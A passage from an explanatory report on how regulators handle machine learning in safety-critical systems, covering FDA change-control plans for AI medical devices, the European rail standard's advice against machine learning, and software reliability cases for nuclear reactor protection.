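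The retrained model detects 364 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 91%, with an interval of 88.2% to 93.8%. It clears 350 of the 400 correct placements, or 87.5%, with an interval of 84.3% to 90.7%. It passes on sensitivity but fails on specificity, so the maker has to record the failure and cannot release this version.

If the test had included 800 correct placements and the model had still scored 87.5%, the interval would have started at 85.2% and the model would have passed. But the maker cannot keep adding images until the model passes, because the plan fixes the size of the test, and a poor model tested enough times may eventually pass by luck. The FDA accepts a repeat test if the maker finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, as corrupted image files might be.

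If a new version passes every test, the maker updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and files the results in its own quality records. The FDA does not have to review the results before hospitals use the new version. The agency gives examples of changes that would still need its review.

| Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software accepts images from further X-ray machines and passes the planned tests | No | The plan covers the change, and the maker followed the protocol |
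| Feeding-tube software also detects collapsed lungs, with equal accuracy | Yes | The plan does not include this function |
| Skin-lesion software accepts images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan covers only ordinary cameras that meet a minimum specification |
| Ventilator software undergoes planned retraining, but the maker uses a different reference standard | Yes | The maker did not follow the protocol |
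| Patient-monitoring software turns out to predict a crisis before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this | Yes | The plan has no method for testing predictions |

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law. The FDA can then seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for only 43 of them, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA authorised the earliest of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

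*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm, which are the kinds of change the FDA gives as examples.

Dabek and colleagues conclude that makers with different levels of experience can obtain a plan, and that the barriers to wider use have not been identified. One plausible barrier is the extra work before submission, which Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) notes. A maker with a plan may do this work for changes it never makes, which it could avoid by waiting until it has an improvement ready. Officials also stress in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar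 for industry, that the plan is optional.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring. The maker carried out the update under a plan authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

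### Intended use and automatic updates

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the approved conditions or patients would be too hard to judge in advance. A maker that wants to extend its cancer-imaging software to patients outside the original population needs a new submission, even if the retrained model works well for them.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee the changes they will want, though the reform it analyses would introduce similar plans in Europe. The FDA can answer that it cannot judge a change nobody has described. A maker can also ask for a revised plan later, but this generally requires a new submission.

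The guidance allows adaptive models. Makers may propose updates that software carries out automatically, even continuously, and the FDA suggests that they set firm limits on what those updates can change. However, according to Morgan Lewis, all of the more than 1,000 AI devices authorised by June 2025 used static models. Testing is probably a bigger obstacle than retraining, because software can adjust a model overnight but someone still has to establish the right answers for new test cases, which for many devices means paying experts.

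In aviation, a retrained network must be analysed again, and the developer has to show that the evidence for the old version still holds or produce it again. The FAA and EASA appear to have no equivalent of a plan that approves future retraining in advance. The difference fits the evidence each sector relies on. A device maker can repeat a sensitivity test on each new version, but an aircraft developer also has to account for unintended behaviour that a test may not reveal.

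### Drift that nobody reports

*AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. If the sensitivity of the feeding-tube software fell from 90% to 85%, it would miss five more of every hundred misplaced tubes. Each one would look like the misses the FDA accepted when it authorised the software.

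A plan could require the maker to look for such a decline. The FDA asks makers whether they will monitor performance in real use, but lets them explain why monitoring is unnecessary. The review of radiology devices found that no public summary described continuous monitoring or drift thresholds for retraining. It recommends that the FDA authorise a plan only if such controls are reported in a standard form. The summaries leave out trade secrets, so some full plans may contain these controls.

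Monitoring is expensive because it needs cases with confirmed answers. To tell a sensitivity of 85% from one of 90%, the margin of error has to be about five percentage points, which takes roughly

*n* = 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 196

confirmed misplaced tubes. If one image in ten shows a misplaced tube, someone has to check about 2,000 images. A radiologist reads all of these images anyway, so the maker could collect the answers cheaply. For a device such as IDx-DR, which gives a result without a doctor, the maker would have to pay for a separate check.

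Models in devices without a predetermined change control plan also drift, and their makers generally need a new FDA submission to retrain them. A plan at least lets a maker repair the model quickly once someone has noticed the problem.

### Reusing the test set

A maker that updates its device often also needs many test cases, and good ones are scarce in medicine. It may therefore want to use the same test set again. Suppose a test gives an unacceptable version a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tests ten such versions on separate test sets, the chance that at least one passes is

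1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A reused test set also stops being independent of the model, because developers learn from the results even if they never train on the set. If a version fails on images of very thin patients, they may add similar images to the training data until it passes. The model may then have adapted to those test images without improving as much on other patients.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats the possible updates as a branching tree. Suppose the developers learn only whether each version passed. Their second version can depend on two possible results and their third on four, so over ten tests there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible versions. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk equally among them, leaving about 0.005% for each. To keep the same margin of error at that level, the developers would need more than five times as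 many test images. If they saw the result for every image, the tree would be far larger, so some methods limit what developers learn from each test.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* proposes less wasteful ways to divide the risk. In its experiments, these guarded against adaptation to the test set and approved a larger share of good updates than existing methods. The FDA has not prescribed a method, but it asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the test set, and how they will replace older data so that the results reflect current patients and care.

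Fresh data remain the most direct answer, and researchers are looking for ways to use less. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a trial design that combines data from trials of earlier versions with new patients, and calculates how many new patients a maker must recruit. The calculation assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones, which is least safe to assume when drift is the reason for the update.

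## Rail: a standard that advises against machine learning

Europe's rail software standard advises against machine learning in every function that has a safety integrity level (SIL), whereas a medical device maker can agree with the FDA in advance on how it will retrain a model. The advice is weaker than a ban and does not apply to other software. Even so, as of December 2026, no learned component appears to make safety decisions on Europe's main lines. The advice matters most for driverless trains on ordinary track, which would need a camera and a neural network to watch the line.

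### How the standard rates techniques

The standard is EN 50716, which covers software for signalling and for trains. CENELEC, the European standards committee for electrical engineering, approved it in October 2023 to replace two older standards, including EN 50128 for signalling and control software.

Engineers first give each function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the tolerable rate of dangerous failures between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ at SIL 3. Each lower level allows a rate ten times higher, so the limit at SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Software with less influence on safety falls under basic integrity.

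Developers then choose their methods from tables in the standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). The tables list techniques for each stage of development and rate each one at every level.

| Rating | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mandatory | Use the technique |
| HR | Highly recommended | Use it, or record why an alternative will do |
| R | Recommended | Consider it as part of a package |
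| - | No recommendation for or against | Nothing |
| NR | Not recommended | Avoid it, or record the reasons for using it |

SIL 1 and SIL 2 always share a rating, and so do SIL 3 and SIL 4. The tables also list approved combinations of techniques. For software architecture at SIL 3 and SIL 4, one combination is defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured method and one more technique from a short list. An independent assessor must accept an approved combination and checks only that the developers applied it correctly. Developers who use a different set have to persuade the assessor that it is good enough.

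"Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" is the thirteenth of 19 entries in the architecture table. CENELEC rates it "-" at basic integrity, which is a recommendation neither for nor against, and NR (not recommended) at SIL 1 to 4.

### What "fault correction" meant

The entry is older than modern machine learning and goes back to IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, on which rail and several other industries based their own standards. The European rail committee was stricter than IEC 61508, whose software part is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and advises against it from SIL 2 up, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

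| Standard | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | No such level | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 (2011) | Open to AI | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023) | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The explanatory entry in EN 50128 was titled "AI Fault Correction" in the contents list from the standard's German publisher, VDE Verlag. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the entry covered predicting faults from trends, correcting them, and supporting maintenance and monitoring. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) gives the same interpretation and adds that the entry concerned only SIL 0, the level that CENELEC later renamed basic integrity. Such an AI might monitor a signalling computer, detect that a memory unit was starting to fail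 and switch to a spare. The computer, a conventional system, would still make the safety decisions.

In the same table, CENELEC also advises against backward recovery, in which a program that finds a fault returns to an earlier state, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. These entries help explain the objection, because software that repairs itself can end up in a state nobody has tested. That would be a reason to keep a fault-correcting AI out of safety functions however well people understood it.

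The AI of that period was also different. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that engineers can mostly verify rule-based symbolic AI by standard methods, but not machine learning. Some early work dealt with rail's most critical function, interlocking, which is the logic that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) cites examples from 1987 and 1991 and classes them as optimisation, a search for good solutions by repeated improvement.

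### The reasons CENELEC gives now

In 2023 CENELEC removed "fault correction" from the title, left the old explanatory entry blank and wrote a new annex about machine learning. The annex lists four problems, all familiar from aviation, and CENELEC is not confident that anyone can solve them with techniques that exist or are in development. Developers must show that the training data are complete enough, find out how much of a model's behaviour their tests have covered, and check its answers in cases that nobody specified. The fourth problem is that a small change in an image can completely change the answer, which CENELEC attributes partly to the model having learned correlations rather than causes.

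EASA has turned most of these problems into objectives that an applicant can try to meet. CENELEC says that the problems have to be overcome before machine learning can count as a viable technique under the standard, but it sets no such objectives and does not specify what would count as overcoming the problems.

### Using a technique against the advice

A developer who wants to use machine learning at SIL 1 or above must justify this in the software quality assurance plan or in a document it refers to. The assessor then decides whether the justification is good enough. Formally, this is a modest requirement, similar to the one for omitting a highly recommended technique.

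The rest of the standard makes a neural network much harder to justify. Static analysis, in which engineers examine code without running it, is highly recommended from SIL 1 upwards, as is measuring how much of the code the tests cover. A developer would need a further justification for each of these recommendations that a neural network cannot meet. Traceability is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and developers cannot justify omitting a mandatory technique. Unless an assessor accepted a looser kind of traceability, such as EASA's records linking each model version to its training data, a network at SIL 3 or 4 could not conform to the standard.

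CENELEC also expects developers to apply the standard to the software around the trained model, including the program that trains it and the platform that runs it. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), Braband of the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland consider this part easy, because a neural network is in principle a fairly simple formula. They think the hard part is that the network's decisions are correct only with a certain probability.

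Before starting any change, including retraining, the supplier must decide whether it is major or minor, and at SIL 1 and above the assessor evaluates that decision. The supplier must then analyse the effect on the whole system and repeat tests to the extent the SIL requires. Rail appears to have no counterpart to the FDA's predetermined change control plan, so a company that retrained its model every month would have to go through this procedure every month.

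### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, with comments due by 26 June. The draft, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces, keeps every rating. CENELEC describes the changes as broadly editorial and says they should clear up misunderstandings about AI. The amendment apparently remains a draft as of December 2026, and publication is expected in April 2027.

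Some readers had evidently taken the NR rating to cover any use of AI in a safety project, including software that helps engineers do their work. The draft's main clarification is that the architecture table covers only functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A language model could therefore draft code for a SIL 4 interlocking without triggering the rating, but people would have to verify the code as they would any other. A neural network inside the same interlocking would still be "not recommended". This distinction is sensible because engineers can read, trace and test code that a model has written, but cannot properly do the same with the model's weights.

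The draft also covers tools that change over time. An engineer who generates test cases with an online model may be unable to repeat the work a few months later if the supplier has replaced the model. CENELEC advises developers to record the version of any model or data set that a tool depends on, and to consider keeping local copies. Outside safety functions, the draft encourages developers to explore AI and suggests uses such as drafting documentation and comparing test results with expected results.

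CENELEC's main reason for keeping the ratings is that rail has no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, gives general guidance on AI inside safety functions, but Ladkin points out that it contains no requirements. He also shows that its description of an AI system does not fit some control systems, including the adaptive flight controls that NASA has tested. Aviation's ED-324/ARP6983 is unfinished.

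Waiting for accepted methods is somewhat circular, since a method usually gains acceptance through projects that use it. Aviation regulators deal with this by working through real applications at low criticality, as the FAA did with Collins. Rail's equivalent starting point is basic integrity, but so little depends on basic-integrity software that nobody has to show how it would behave at SIL 1.

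The draft also drops a 2023 statement that industry was integrating machine learning into products only where rigorous software verification was not required. It keeps the four problems almost word for word.

### Why open lines need a camera

Fully automatic metros date to the 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe and Lille, according to *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a 2024 paper by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority. Conventional software controls these trains, which exchange signals with equipment along the track. Tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform-edge doors keep people and objects off the line, so the trains have little need to detect obstacles.

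Main lines are open to their surroundings, and *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) lists trespassers, animals, trackside fires, floods, and vehicles on level crossings among the hazards drivers watch for. The British manual of rules for drivers is 948 pages long. Automation can already handle acceleration and braking on such lines. On London's Thameslink route, trains drive themselves through the central section at up to 24 an hour, while a driver on board watches the line and takes over when something goes wrong.

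Replacing that driver is mainly a problem of perception. The attraction of an autonomous train is that it can run on existing track, without engineers having to fence the whole network and fit it with metro equipment. The train would have to read trackside signals and recognise a person or a fallen tree in changing light and weather, and, as with runway signs, nobody can write the rules for this. Following the advice in EN 50716 would therefore mean keeping the driver, since the architecture table lists no other technique that could do the job.

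Erskine and Milburn propose allowing the learned component only to make the train's instructions more restrictive, for example by braking for an obstacle. An established automatic protection system, built to SIL 4, would continue to enforce speed limits and stop the train before an occupied section of track. If the learned component wrongly told the train to speed up or pass a red signal, the protection system would override it. This protects against dangerous commands but not against obstacles that the camera misses, because the protection system has no information about them.

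Leaning towards caution also has drawbacks. A camera system that examines ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in a million would stop the train unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of running. Each emergency stop can injure standing passengers and delay the trains behind.

### What the French authority would ask for

EPSF, the French rail safety authority, describes how it might approve such a system in a discussion note, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency says it has no expertise in machine learning and wants to start a conversation with people who do. Its staff consulted researchers and companies, including Numalis, which also worked on EASA's MLEAP project.

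EPSF authorises whole vehicles or whole fixed installations, not individual components, and the applicant has to show that the new system does not lower the overall safety of the railway. The agency therefore looks first at what the train does in response to each output from the model. In its example, a camera system classifies the view ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train continues if there is no obstacle and makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it speeds up to the maximum permitted, because a train that stops beside a fire could catch fire.

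| What is ahead | Errors that change nothing | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Animal, tree or rock, since the train brakes anyway | No obstacle, or smoke, which makes the train speed up |
| Smoke from a fire | None | Any other answer, since the train may stop or fail to speed up |

The model's overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to safety. A network that confuses trees with rocks half the time could be acceptable, while one that is right on 99.9% of images could be dangerous if its few errors were mistaking people for smoke. The safety case has to show how often the answers "no obstacle" and "smoke" are each correct.

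EPSF sets four requirements and attaches 16 open questions to them. The table gives one question for each.

| Requirement | What it could mean for an obstacle detector | One of the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant shows an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use | A miss rate for people on the track, at given speeds and in given light and weather | How many tests are enough? |
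| Someone monitors whether that accuracy lasts | Noticing that a camera has aged or that the network has installed a new type of signal | Is it possible to track changes in the surroundings continuously? |
| Investigators can reproduce what the system did | A frozen model, and a recorder that keeps its inputs | Should the recorder keep raw images or processed ones? |
| People have the skills and tools to question an output | Investigators can explain why it missed an obstacle | Can the system tell by itself that fog is too thick for it? |

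For now EPSF takes the third requirement to mean that learning stops when the system enters service, so it would accept only static models. It also restricts the discussion to perception models that pass their output to a conventional program, which then decides what to do. EPSF says models that make the safety decision themselves need further study.

Systems that only assist a person raise a different problem. EPSF gives the example of software that looks for cracks in rails and suggests maintenance. An engineer can inspect a crack that the software reports, but has no reason to inspect one that it missed. EPSF therefore wants staff to know that such systems can make mistakes, and to have other ways to check them.

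### How good an obstacle detector would have to be

Boucault and colleagues (2024) find it difficult to imagine a formal proof of a learned component's accuracy, so they assume that part of the safety argument will be statistical. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains how a statistical argument could fit into a safety integrity level (SIL). Engineers normally allocate the SIL's tolerable failure rate to random hardware faults. With a learned component, they would reserve part of that rate for the model's wrong answers.

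Take a function at the upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, and give half of that to the model. Suppose also that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours. These figures are only illustrative. The model may then miss at most

*p* = (0.5 × 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

of the obstacles, or one in 200,000. By the rule that *n* trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/*n*, the developer would need around 600,000 obstacles without a miss. To meet that many in normal traffic, trains would have to run for 600 million hours. Staged or simulated obstacles would be quicker, provided that they were as varied as real ones.

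At the upper limit of SIL 1, the same calculation allows one miss in 200. Showing this takes about 600 obstacles, which a company could stage on a test track. A detector that missed 1% of obstacles would use up the entire SIL 1 budget and leave nothing for hardware faults, even though, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues remark, people regard 99% accuracy as excellent in ordinary AI applications.

The SIL assigned to obstacle detection therefore matters a great deal. EPSF cites a European regulation that sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for technical failures that could directly cause a catastrophic accident. It allows a looser target if the applicant can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. For obstacles, that level depends largely on human drivers, who get tired and often cannot stop in time even when they see the danger. Erskine and Milburn write that drivers too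 often notice a hazard too late to avoid an accident, so a camera system that matched a driver might need far less reliability than SIL 4 requires.

To take this route, an applicant would need to know how often drivers fail to react to obstacles, but Erskine and Milburn found accident statistics on human performance hard to obtain. They also doubt that matching human performance would satisfy the public. Drawing on research into self-driving cars, they suggest that people may accept an autonomous system only if it is about 100 times better than the average driver.

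### Projects and approvals up to 2026

Erskine and Milburn report that in 2019 the French operator SNCF hoped to have fully autonomous trains by 2025, and the German operator Deutsche Bahn aimed for driverless operation by 2023. These plans have slipped. In 2022 Braband and Schäbe knew of no approval in any industry for an AI that was solely responsible for a safety decision. They overlooked the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, but their statement seems to have been accurate for rail. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, reports that railways still do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles.

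The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led, worked on the safety case for a driverless regional train. It seems to have produced methods but no approved train. One paper from this line of work, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), covers how to combine safety assurance with regular model updates. It cites the CENELEC standards and EASA's 2021 guidance on Level 1 systems, which EPSF also cites. Rail researchers have had to borrow from aviation because their own standard lists the problems without saying what evidence would show they are solved.

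The best-known driverless trains on an open line are in Western Australia, where the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains under a system called AutoHaul. The Australian rail safety regulator accepted its safety case. The trains cross remote country with few people near the track, and Erskine and Milburn note that the project did not solve every problem of monitoring the line. The approval shows that a regulator will accept a driverless train where obstacles are rare, but not that it would trust a neural network to detect obstacles near a city.

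The rating can keep learned components out of safety functions without anyone refusing an application, because a company that expects an assessor to object has little reason to spend years on one. The lack of approvals is therefore not evidence that authorities have been turning applicants away.

### A sound default or a category error?

Supporters of the rating can point out that it places the burden of proof on the developer, as most safety rules do. The four problems in CENELEC's annex are real, and the standard still allows machine learning if the developer can justify it convincingly. A mistake on a railway could also kill many people at once, whereas a patient whose disease IDx-DR misses may well have another test later.

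Critics can argue that the rule confuses two technologies. The committee that wrote the original entry was thinking of programs that repair faults, and the rating carried over to neural networks because both are called AI. If Ladkin is right about symbolic AI, the rating was too harsh on the technology it was written for and happens to fit today's technology better. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) treats IEC 61508 as having in effect forbidden AI in critical infrastructure, and expects the EU's new law to allow uses that would save energy and make cities more sustainable.

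The historical objection is much weaker now, because in 2023 CENELEC gave new reasons specific to machine learning. The draft amendment also removes the worst side effect, the doubt about whether engineers may use AI tools. A stronger objection is that the tables rate techniques without regard to their purpose. Advice against a technique helps a developer who can choose another from the same table, as the developer of an interlocking can. For obstacle detection, the relevant comparison is between a neural network and a human driver, and the table has no place for it. Like EASA's ceiling at DAL C, the rating also makes no exception for small networks that engineers can analyse completely.

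The rating is hardest to defend at SIL 1. IEC 61508 is neutral at that level, and EASA is prepared to consider learned components up to DAL C, which has the same failure limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The layout of the rail tables may partly explain the rating. SIL 1 and SIL 2 always share a rating, so CENELEC could not copy IEC 61508's neutral rating at SIL 1 without also relaxing SIL 2.

At SIL 3 and 4, EN 50716's advice against machine learning makes little practical difference, because no developer could collect enough evidence for an obstacle detector even if CENELEC dropped the advice. But if a national authority accepted the human driver as the benchmark and assigned obstacle detection to SIL 1, a company could gather the evidence on a test track, and the advice would become the main barrier.

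## Nuclear power: learned systems kept outside the safety function

Nuclear regulators have no equivalent of the European rail standard's advice against machine learning, yet no learned component appears to perform a safety function in a commercial nuclear plant as of December 2026. An applicant who proposed one would face conditions developed for ordinary software. Regulators let software shut down a reactor, but they limit the reliability that the operator can claim for it and look for a second system that works differently. Britain settled the main conditions at Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that began generating electricity in 1995.

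### Two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

A reactor protection system monitors signals such as temperature and neutron flux. When one of them passes a set limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the reaction and starts the pumps and valves that keep the fuel cool. Sizewell B has two such systems. Each has four channels and acts when two of them signal that a limit has been passed (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). One broken channel therefore can't prevent a shutdown or cause a needless one.

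The primary system runs on computers and covers every fault in the design basis, the list of accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. The secondary system does not use computers. A minister told Parliament that it would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

Extra channels do little to protect against a software mistake, because all four computers run the same program and tend to fail on the same input. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that such common-mode failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability the operator could claim for each system.

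Assessors used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) for the primary system, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). The final requirement was only one in 1,000 (10⁻³), according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000). A regulator can use sensitivity analysis to judge whether a lower reliability is good enough. Analysts model every accident they can foresee, then vary the reliability they assume for the software and calculate how much the plant's total risk rises. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, describes this method.

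The secondary system is the main reason 10⁻³ could be enough. In *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, Welbourne gives a typical target of less than one release of radioactivity in a million years, and says some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. To meet that target for such faults, the protection as a whole must fail on fewer than one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). The table assumes that the secondary system fails on one demand in 10,000 and that the two systems fail independently.

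| How often the fault happens | Unprotected faults per year with the primary system alone | With both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times a year | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 100 years | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Once in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁷ | Backup not needed |

For rare faults, the primary system is good enough by itself, so the secondary system can be simpler and cover only the common ones.

### 250 person-years of checking

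Britain's nuclear regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, refused to let the primary system operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Littlewood and colleagues explain that nobody could calculate the reliability of software from its design, so the inspectorate asked for a "multi-legged" case, with several separate lines of argument. The operator had to show, among other things, that the requirements were correct, that an independent team had verified the program, and that another independent assessment had examined the finished product.

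Welbourne describes how reviewers then read the documents and the code, and traced each requirement to the part of the program that implemented it. Analysts examined the code with software tools. They also showed that the machine code in the computers matched the source code. A faulty translation could have added an error that no review of the source code would find. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers analysis done after the programmers had written the software. Testers then fed the system simulated sequences of plant signals, called random trajectories.

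This work took about 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or roughly two lines per person per working day. Littlewood and colleagues call it very expensive for the modest reliability that the regulator accepted.

By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 3,000 failure-free demands to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. Littlewood notes that the extensive statistical testing of the Sizewell B software took place after licensing, so the regulator must have relied mainly on other evidence. Littlewood and colleagues generally rate deterministic evidence, such as a proof that the code meets its requirement, above statistical evidence.

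Salako and Zhao give another reason for caution about test results. The 3/*n* rule assumes that each test is independent of the last, but software failures can cluster, because similar inputs tend to trigger the same fault. In their model, a program fails on a fraction *x* of demands, and a failure follows another failure with probability *λ*. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

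If failures are independent, a program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If *λ* is 0.9, meaning failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 74%, so testers would probably pass a program that does not meet the requirement. They can reduce this risk by choosing each trajectory at random and resetting the system between tests.

### Why the backup has to be different in kind

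Welbourne describes a French series of about 20 reactors with a computer-based protection system, whose claimed probability of failure on demand is about 10⁻⁴, and a simpler computer-based support system claimed at 10⁻². Canada's Darlington plant has two computer-based shutdown systems, each claimed at about 10⁻⁴. Late in that project, the Canadian regulator asked for much more evidence, including requirements written in formal logic and about 10,000 successful shutdowns in random tests.

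A second computer system adds less protection than it seems to, because separately written programs tend to fail together. The US National Research Council's review *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) gives an example from mathematical software. The integral of √(*x* + 1/*x* − 2) from 0 to 1 is 4/3, but four out of five widely used packages gave −4/3, although different teams had written them in different languages and countries. In one experiment it cites, eight of 27 programmers mishandled the same special case, three points on a straight line, often because of quite different errors.

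The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had by then taken the position that applicants must assume a software error can disable all copies of a system at once. If that could remove a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing it or a suitable substitute. The backup can be another digital system, lower-grade equipment, or an operator with enough time and information to act. The National Research Council supported this position but rejected the idea that using different vendors or programming languages is likely to make two programs independent.

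Even when the backup is hard-wired, engineers cannot simply multiply its failure rate by the software's. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* that some demands are harder than others for both systems. An earthquake, for example, can damage both. Engineers usually know how often the hardware fails on each type of demand, but they may know only an average for the software. Bishop and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the software fails on exactly those demands where the backup is weakest.

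Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that the backup fails on 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Its average failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying this by a software failure rate of 10⁻³ gives a joint failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. But if all the software's failures fall on the hard demands, both systems fail on 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of all demands, about 90 times the first estimate. The engineers could make this calculation only because the backup was simple enough that they knew its failure rate on each type of demand.

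Britain has kept both the modest reliability claims and the diverse backup. Hinkley Point C, now under construction, has a large software-based protection system, and the current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), was inspecting tests of it in Germany in March 2024. Testing plays a significant role in the safety justification, according to ONR (2024). The Health and Safety Executive, which reviewed the design before ONR existed, recorded a reduction in the reliability claims for its computer-based systems. For another design, the UK HPR1000, ONR found significant shortfalls in the makers' evidence of how they had developed the main computer platform. It accepted a programme of work to address the shortfalls and a secondary protection system built on a hardware-based platform.

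### What a neural network would face

The cap on reliability claims makes it practical to test a learned component, because a simulator can produce 3,000 shutdown demands in a few days. British inspectors have generally accepted, without special justification, a claim that complex technology fails about once in ten demands. About 30 demands without a failure are enough to support that claim.

The other legs of the safety case are harder to satisfy with a neural network. Most of the checking at Sizewell B compared code with written requirements, which is not possible for a network's weights. The remaining evidence would be statistical, and in 1998 Littlewood and colleagues reported that no dynamic test of numerical reliability was yet proven enough to be definitive. ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, still uses a multi-legged procedure, so a good test score would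 be only one part of the case.

Retraining would also be difficult. Littlewood and colleagues warn that any change to software can have an unlimited effect, including a change to recalibration data, which they call another form of software. On that view, an operator who replaced a network's weights would be installing a new program and would have to show again that the plant was safe.

### The NRC's gap analysis

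In the United States, the NRC began reviewing in June 2023 whether its rules were adequate for AI. The resulting report, prepared with help from the Southwest Research Institute and published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. The NRC says the framework is generally sufficient, though more guidance may help in some areas.

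The report identified possible gaps in 71 guides, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation by an NRC data scientist. It sorted them into eight categories. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Category | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A guide assumes that a person will read a gauge, but software now does it |
| Special computations | A guide accepts certain calculation methods, and a network replaces one of them |
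| Preoperational and initial testing | The list of systems to test before start-up omits the learned component |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | A guide protects the air in a control room where nobody works |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Scheduled tests would not reveal that a model has drifted |
| Software for critical applications | A guide asks for evidence that a network cannot supply |
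| Radiation safety support | A model estimates doses that a specialist used to calculate |
| Miscellaneous, including training and human factors | Staff have no training in when to distrust the model |

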